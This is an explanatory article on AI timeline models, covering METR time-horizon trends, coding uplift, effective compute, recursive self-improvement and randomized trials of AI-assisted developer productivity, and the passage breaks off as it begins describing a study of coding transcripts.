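# Simple and detailed models of AI timelines, and whether AI can speed up its own research

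## What a timeline model is and what it must assume

A timeline model calculates a date for some future AI milestone from assumptions about computing power, research effort and the abilities of today's AI systems. The result is usually a probability distribution over possible dates. The forecaster picks a plausible range for each assumption, and a computer runs the calculation many times, each time with values drawn at random from those ranges. The share of runs that reach the milestone by 2030 serves as the probability that it arrives by 2030.

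Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, distinguishes model-based timelines from judgment-based ones, in which people weigh the arguments and name a date. In practice, forecasters mix the two. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped build the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), ran it with his own settings and got a median of late 2030 for the automation of coding. He then changed that to mid-2032 on his own judgment, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. He and his co-authors also acknowledge that only some of their parameter values are supported by data and that the rest are guesses.

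Any timeline model needs assumptions about how fast computing power and the research workforce will grow, how those inputs turn into more capable AI, and how capable AI must be to reach the milestone being forecast. It also needs an assumption about how much AI speeds up AI research, which forecasters disagree about most.

That last idea is older than the models. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain, and reached a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback by splitting AI research into tasks and letting AI raise the pace of research as it took over more of them. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues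 published *AI 2027*, a narrative scenario with timeline models behind it. Their single most likely year for human-level AI was 2027, but their medians were later. Some of the same people replaced those models with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, published a much smaller related model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

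### The milestone comes first

Timeline forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project reports that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent.

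Modellers therefore prefer narrower milestones, with a test attached to each.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| 99% automation of AI research | AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development; humans do the rest |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all AI research, with research taste (skill at choosing directions and experiments) equal to the best human's |
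| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | On nearly every cognitive task, AI matches or beats the leading human specialists |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is as far above the best humans as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did |

Within a single model, these milestones can fall years apart. In Lifland's December 2025 runs, superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within one year in 26% of cases and within three years in 43%. So in most runs, using the coding date as the date of superintelligence would give an error of more than three years. The gap also depends on how fast AIs improve at research taste. In a comment on the model, its AI Futures Project author reported that changing this one setting lengthened the gap from 1 year to 1.75 years under Daniel Kokotajlo's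 parameters.

Dates are even harder to compare across models. Kwa's median for 99% automation is late 2032, while he describes the AI Futures Model's fast case as reaching superintelligence by about mid-2031. These dates don't contradict each other, even though they put superintelligence before 99% automation, because the two models have different mechanisms. Kwa's model doesn't represent research taste separately and never lets automation reach 100%, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast of superintelligence. Transformative AI is harder still to date, because it depends on factors outside the laboratory, including regulation and how quickly businesses adopt the technology.

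A forecast also needs a stated condition. Until August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some of them had assumed no slowdown, while their documentation implied the opposite. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives the group's newest dates, under a similar condition. It forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and gives a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

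### What makes a model simple

AI timeline models range from three parameters to more than thirty. Lifland and colleagues' three-parameter model extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives to programmers from its present size, its doubling time and the size that would correspond to an Automated Coder. METR's 8-parameter model adds research labour, computing power, and a loop in which automation speeds up further automation. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, by Kwa's count, and treats coding and research taste as separate skills that improve at separate rates.

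"Simple" here means having few parameters and few mechanisms. The two usually go together, but the parameter count understates how much some models assume. Kwa's eight parameters do not include the year-by-year paths he assumes for computing power and human labour, in which the workforce doubles annually until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. The three-parameter model needs no such paths only because it assumes that whatever has been driving the trend will continue to do so.

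### Effective compute

More capable AI comes from more computing power and from better methods. Forecasters combine the two into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when methods need less training compute to reach the same level of ability. A company with four times the chips, and methods that need a third of the computation, has 12 times the effective compute.

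*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures efficiency by the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2, which better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Nearly every timeline model depends on the rate of efficiency improvement, but estimates that cover the whole process of building an AI model range widely, from 3.5 to 10 times a year.

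A small change in the milestone can require much more effective compute. In Kwa's model, the automated share of research rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. At the midpoint of his range for the steepness of that curve, going from 90% automation to 99% takes about 900 times more effective compute. At the growth rate he assumes for early 2026, around 13-fold a year, that would take more than two and a half years, not counting any speedup from the automation itself.

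The multiplication assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that efficiency in the main stage of training rose 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If so, a company could not count on better algorithms to replace chips it doesn't have. Lifland and colleagues call the idea that training compute is a single number that determines ability "increasingly fraught". Their website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default, a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

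### How labour and compute combine

Research needs labour, from people or from AIs doing people's work, and computing power for experiments. An elasticity is the percentage by which research output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If labour has an elasticity of 0.55, 1% more labour gives about 0.55% more research output. For larger changes the elasticity acts as an exponent, so doubling labour multiplies output by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

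The simplest rule for combining two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Research output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles output, since 1.46 × 1.37 is 2. The exponents come from Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, 2026), and he is unsure of them. He also finds a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, doubling labour would multiply output by between 1.23 and 1.62.

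Cobb-Douglas has a property that some forecasters dislike: with enough labour, output grows without limit even if nobody adds a single chip. The more general form, called CES for "constant elasticity of substitution", has an extra parameter, σ, for how easily one input can stand in for the other:

Research output = [0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1 the inputs are complements, like left and right shoes, and the scarce one holds back the whole. When σ is above 1 they are substitutes. At exactly 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. With compute fixed, research output rises by these factors:

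| Increase in labour | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.51 |
| 10-fold | 1.98 | 3.55 | 4.79 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.22 | 44.7 | 318 |

The choice hardly matters for a doubling, but it determines the forecast for a thousandfold increase, which is the sort of increase these models produce once AI does the research. The data all come from the small increases at the top of the table, and Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases below about 30-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure substitution between labour and experimental compute, and describe it as inconclusive. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues, without measuring it, that the two substitute for each other more easily in AI research than economists' estimates suggest.

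### Three kinds of speed-up

"AI makes our researchers four times as productive" can mean several things, and many disputes come from confusing them. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up writing software. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, including thinking, meetings and reading results. The overall R&D speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress itself.

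The size of the speedup depends on what is measured. Kwa (2026) works through the chain with a figure from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If that is a coding uplift of 8, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then Cobb-Douglas gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Raising that to Greenblatt's labour exponent, with compute fixed, makes research 1.77 times as fast. Greenblatt credits only about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which extra labour does not speed up, so by his accounting overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast.

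Estimates of the researcher uplift needed to double the overall pace also vary widely. Kwa's calculation gives 3.5-fold, Redwood Research's gives about 5.3-fold, and Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Model as implying about 8-fold. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Its staff survey had put that uplift at 4-fold, which implies a requirement of about 40-fold. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that figure and suspects that the survey may not have measured any well-defined kind of uplift.

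This matters because Anthropic's safety policy bases its threshold on the overall pace of progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. Lifland and colleagues use METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to estimate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 at Anthropic, though the company redacted most of the key evidence in that report. With Greenblatt's constants, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a researcher uplift of about 3.7.

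Researcher uplift is hard to measure because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher spends 5 hours of a 40-hour week drawing five charts. AI cuts the time per chart to six minutes, and the researcher now draws fifty. The old week's work would take 35.5 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.13. The new week's work would have taken 85 hours without it, an uplift of 2.1. The gain in value lies between these figures, since few people need fifty charts, and METR (2026) shows that this ordering follows from the standard economics of price indices. Greenblatt also distinguishes making everyone X times faster from hiring X times as many people, which is worth much less. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold speed-up of coders is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in their number.

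### Recursive self-improvement

The phrase goes back at least to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 2000s, who was extending Good's argument, and it has since picked up incompatible meanings. Whitfill and Cunningham of METR surveyed them in a 2026 note. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback in which AI's abilities help improve AI. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that develops its successors with no human involvement.

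In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, and the concept doesn't help a forecaster predict dates. Full autonomy is a clearer event, but it wouldn't necessarily make progress accelerate. An AI could run all AI research by itself and still slow down if each discovery made the next one harder to find. Good overlooked that possibility when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Progress could also accelerate a great deal with humans still doing part of the work.

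A timeline model needs the strength of the feedback, expressed as an elasticity. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles while human labour and computing power stay fixed. Efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate only if the flow of new improvements doubles too. If the elasticity of that flow to efficiency, counting all the help from the better AI, is 0.8, the flow rises only 1.74-fold and growth slows by 13%. If it is 1.2, the flow rises 2.3-fold and growth speeds up by 15%, then speeds up again at the next doubling. Cunningham and colleagues call the second case self-sustaining acceleration. No AI company has come close to meeting the condition that outside inputs stay fixed. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year.

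## Extending a single trend to a date

The simplest timeline models contain no computing power, no workforce and no feedback. The forecaster picks a measure of AI ability that has been growing exponentially, estimates how long it takes to double, decides which value counts as the milestone, and solves for the date:

Time remaining = doubling time × log₂(milestone value ÷ present value)

Because of the logarithm, some errors move the date much more than others. If the present value is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, which is a few months for the measures below. The same error in the doubling time doubles or halves the whole wait. If a forecaster knows the milestone value only to within a factor of a thousand, the possible dates span about ten doubling times.

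### Time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR assembled tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, 228 of them by January 2026, each with an automatic test of success. It paid professionals to do the tasks against the clock and took the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

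Success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

When the task length equals the horizon, the success rate is 50%. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the fall is usually gradual. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but just over one hour at 80%.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Its chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so the horizon does not imply a 50% chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

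GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of around a second, and GPT-4 had one of about four minutes. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. More recent models improved faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. None took a person more than 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) used new, harder tasks. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models.

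Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the formula gives these dates:

| Task length | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| 125 work-years | 13.2 | November 2030 | July 2034 |

METR's original extrapolation put the work-month in 2030, so the faster trend has brought that milestone forward by more than two years.

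Choosing between the two columns takes judgement. When Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, about five hours, Cotra extended the trend to the end of 2026, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The long-run pace implied a bit less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster. Within months, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets. As of November 2026, growth was still about tenfold a year.

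### Which horizon would mean automation

The table's rows are years apart, and nobody knows which, if any, corresponds to automated AI research. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Moving the milestone from a work-month to 125 work-years delays the date by about three years at the recent pace and six years at the older pace.

Very long horizons are also poorly defined. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets a manager's regular feedback over a three-year project, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR's tasks don't show which meaning applies because none of them involves going back and forth with a human, whereas most months-long work is collaborative. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an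 AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Some work also isn't worth handing to an AI that is less than 98% reliable, and METR has far too few tasks to measure horizons at that level.

METR's tasks are also more self-contained and better specified than most jobs. The people METR timed had no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. AIs did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A related METR study found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed automatic tests. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

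Research requires judgement as well as code, and the November update included some tasks that test it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AIs designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and AIs were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks with automatic scoring are also the easiest to train on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range that decided the estimates at the time, and that most of them were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train for.

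Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast dates by only about 18 months at the recent pace, because it amounts to about five doublings. Naam's more serious objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the doubling time is wrong for real research work, and every date in the table is too early. But four months is a short period for estimating a trend.

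### How precise the measurements are

METR's error bars are wide. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The error bars are wide mainly because METR uses a small number of tasks, so a few more successes on long ones can raise an estimate a lot.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tried a range of reasonable alternatives. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the whole curve and raise the 50% horizon. When Barry counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, which can only improve the AI's record, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9. Other curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut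 the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, and correcting for noise in the task lengths could lower estimates by 25% to 40%.

These errors have little effect on the predicted date of a milestone. A 40% reduction delays it by about three quarters of a doubling, or under three months. Errors that grow with task length would matter more, because they distort the doubling time. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If it overestimated the long tasks more than the short ones, recent AIs would look too capable and the trend too steep.

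ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through the whole calculation. The horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check could not test whether METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time. The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

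A deeper problem is that doubling the time a task takes a human may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate from data, rather than assume, how difficulty for an AI rises with human time. They find that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AIs crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. An exponential trend in hours can forecast automation only if the next several doublings are about as hard to achieve as the last ones were.

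### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project once called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. By summer 2026 the group gave more weight to coding uplift, mainly because it was more confident about what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

Its three-parameter model extrapolates uplift − 1. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so subtracting 1 leaves AI's contribution. Daniel Kokotajlo's median values are a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift − 1. Uplift − 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that is about 21 months.

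| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Time to an uplift of 20 | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 8 months | 34 months | Mid-2029 |

The 3.5-month doubling time is based on Anthropic's staff surveys. The reported uplift was 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, so (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model for its date, so AI Futures Project forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both had the impression that growth was slower.

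Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate (uplift − 1) by the same factor, this doesn't affect the estimated doubling time. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Some of the twelvefold rise could come from these differences, and two data points aren't enough to tell how much.

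The choice of threshold has little effect on the date. The full AI Futures Model implies an uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20 because AIs can do coding tasks less efficiently than humans and still be useful. Using 32 adds less than four months. The present value matters far more when it is close to 1, because (uplift − 1) is then very small. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Reaching 20 from there takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months, compared with 13 months from the survey's figure of 4. The model avoids relying on a milestone that nobody can define, but it depends on a present value that is hard to measure, so it is an improvement only if experiments and company records can narrow that value down.

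### Revenue

The third trend is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The AI Futures Project relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than to the date. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder. One advantage of using the index is that the revenue forecast adjusts automatically if data centres are built more slowly or AI research speeds up.

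The weak point is again the milestone, because there isn't much evidence for choosing one level of revenue over another. If the forecaster guesses ten times present revenue, the wait is a year at tenfold annual growth, or 17 months at fivefold, the lower end of the group's median of five- to sevenfold. A guess of a hundred times doubles the wait. Revenue also depends on things other than the AI's ability, including how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and the profit it makes on each request. Even if those stayed constant, revenue might not keep growing exponentially with the index. A company could also keep its strongest AI for its own researchers, and might then automate coding with little sign of it in sales.

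Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating horizon, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and he took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is limited evidence, because the same few people guessed the milestone value for all three trends. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift values.

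### If computing power grows more slowly

One obvious driver of these trends is the growth of computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens to the time horizon if that growth slows. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments that need computing power:

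Horizon = F(A × C)

Yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is compute for experiments. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles into growing λ/b times as fast. Both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that a 1% increase in training compute always raised the horizon by the same percentage. Call that percentage k. Then, with training and experimental compute growing together:

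Growth rate of horizon = k × (1 + λ/b) × growth rate of compute

If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and the date at 80% success to seven years later than the simple trend implied. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more, since more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years.

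Those dates start from the old seven-month trend. At the recent pace, the horizon reaches one month in 2027, before the projected slowdown, so the delay would mostly affect milestones of a work-year or longer. The recent pace is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Horizon growth has gone from about threefold to tenfold a year, and proportionality would require compute growth to have sped up just as much. If Kwa is right that compute is only tripling each year, something besides compute has been raising the horizon. The equations leave out research labour, both human and AI, so they can't represent an AI that speeds up its own development.

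### If the doublings get shorter

The doubling time may not stay constant. Kwa's January note gives an argument for superexponential growth, which is that an AI that could do everything humans can would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches one work-year in April 2028 instead of October, and 125 work-years in February 2029 instead of November 2030. Infinitely many doublings would take 36 months in total. According to Kwa, changing the parameter that controls this effect in the AI Futures Model can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

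Past data aren't enough to tell how large the effect is. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares METR's trend line, which has an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), with a competing hypothesis. METR also found that an exponential fits the data to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that an exponential and three other growth curves fit later results about equally well. The exponential reaches a 125-year horizon in July 2032 on average, while a steadily accelerating curve reaches it in December 2029. A METR researcher replied that the record back to 2019 would probably favour an exponential or something slightly faster, but a new fit that included the older models still couldn't distinguish between the curves.

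### Counting feedback twice

AI was already helping with AI research while the trend was being measured, so a forecaster who adds a speedup from AI to the trend may count some of that help twice. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

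If AI help makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months with that help, the doubling time without it would be about 6.1 months. A forecaster who mistakes 3.6 months for the unaided doubling time and applies the speed-up again gets a doubling every 2.1 months, and a one-month horizon arrives in under six months instead of nine and a half. The AI Futures Model used to contain a similar mistake. It treated the present rate of progress as the rate that humans alone would have achieved, which caused little error while AI help was negligible. The group corrected this in summer 2026 because it would have made the forecast for the Automated Coder too early.

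How much a trend already reflects AI speeding up its own research depends on the years it covers. METR had measured the 89-day doubling time by January 2026, using models from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at only 1.25 in September 2025, so AI assistance can't explain much of that earlier acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. A forecaster who credits all of the faster trend to AI assistance would therefore overestimate the feedback and underestimate how fast humans could make progress without AI.

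Extending a trend unchanged still assumes that any further help AI gives to research will just offset whatever makes progress harder, including slower growth in computing power. If that help grows faster than the obstacles, the trend will bend upward, and predicting when requires a model with a separate term for AI's effect on its own progress.

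## Testing how much AI helps with research

To model how AI speeds up its own development, researchers need to estimate how much AI helps now, how fast that help is growing and which parts of research it helps with. The range of tasks AI helps with matters as much as how much it helps on each one. If an AI could write code instantly but did nothing else, a researcher who spends half the week coding could at most double their output, because they would still have to do the other half of their work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They point out that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and provide much less evidence about how well AI generates and ranks ideas.

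Most benchmarks measure what an AI can do alone. To measure uplift, researchers compare how long the same work takes people with and without AI. Someone repeating a task has already learned from the first attempt, so the cleanest comparison randomly assigns each task to be done with or without AI.

### METR's first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such an experiment for METR. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task.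 When it was, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Listing the tasks before the coin flip prevents AI from changing what counts as output. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed changes and found gains of 14% to 51%, but AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. Laboratory studies fix the tasks in advance but tend to use easy ones. In one, programmers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI, which had probably been trained on a lot of similar code.

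Becker and colleagues measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

Effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside economists predicted a 39% reduction, and outside machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

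The developers believed their uplift was 1.25, but it was measured at 0.84. Some forecasters estimate the growth of coding uplift from staff surveys by assuming that staff exaggerate (uplift − 1) by a constant factor. That assumption fails here, because the true value of (uplift − 1) was −0.16 and the perceived value was +0.25, and multiplying by an exaggeration factor can't make a negative number positive. The assumption is more plausible for recent surveys, where the true value is probably well above zero.

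The slowdown persisted across many different analyses of the data. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six and unclear evidence on the rest. Many of the supported explanations were specific to the setting, in which experts worked on mature code with high standards. The trial is therefore good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these experts down on this work, but it did not test newer tools or research tasks.

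### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The table shows the results of both trials as uplift, the time without AI divided by the time with it.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
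| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. The returning developers seem to have gained a lot since the first trial, but only 10 of the original 16 came back, and they may have differed from those who didn't.

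METR considers its new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose AI saves nothing on nine two-hour tasks but cuts a tenth from 20 hours to two. AI then nearly halves the total time, from 38 hours to 20, but the trial would show no saving if the developer held back the tenth task.

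The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the refusals more common. Other problems were smaller. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Developers who used agents (AIs that carry out a job by themselves) often did something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true effect, but adds that the bias is limited because refusals and withheld tasks were a minority. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration". However, the withheld tasks don't prove a large effect, because METR knows only that developers expected AI to help with them, and developers' expectations in the first trial were wrong by more than 40 percentage points.

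The 4% saving among new developers corresponds to an uplift of 1.04, the same value that Kokotajlo uses as a rough lower bound in the three-parameter model. The bound is weak because the interval extends to a 9% slowdown. We also can't calculate a doubling time from the two trials, because the simple model extrapolates the logarithm of (uplift − 1), which is undefined for the first trial, where uplift − 1 is negative.

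### Coding transcripts

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of refusals, since nobody has to give up AI. In a February 2026 study published in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts from METR technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A transcript shows what the person asked for and what the agent did, but not how long the person would have taken alone, so that has to be estimated.

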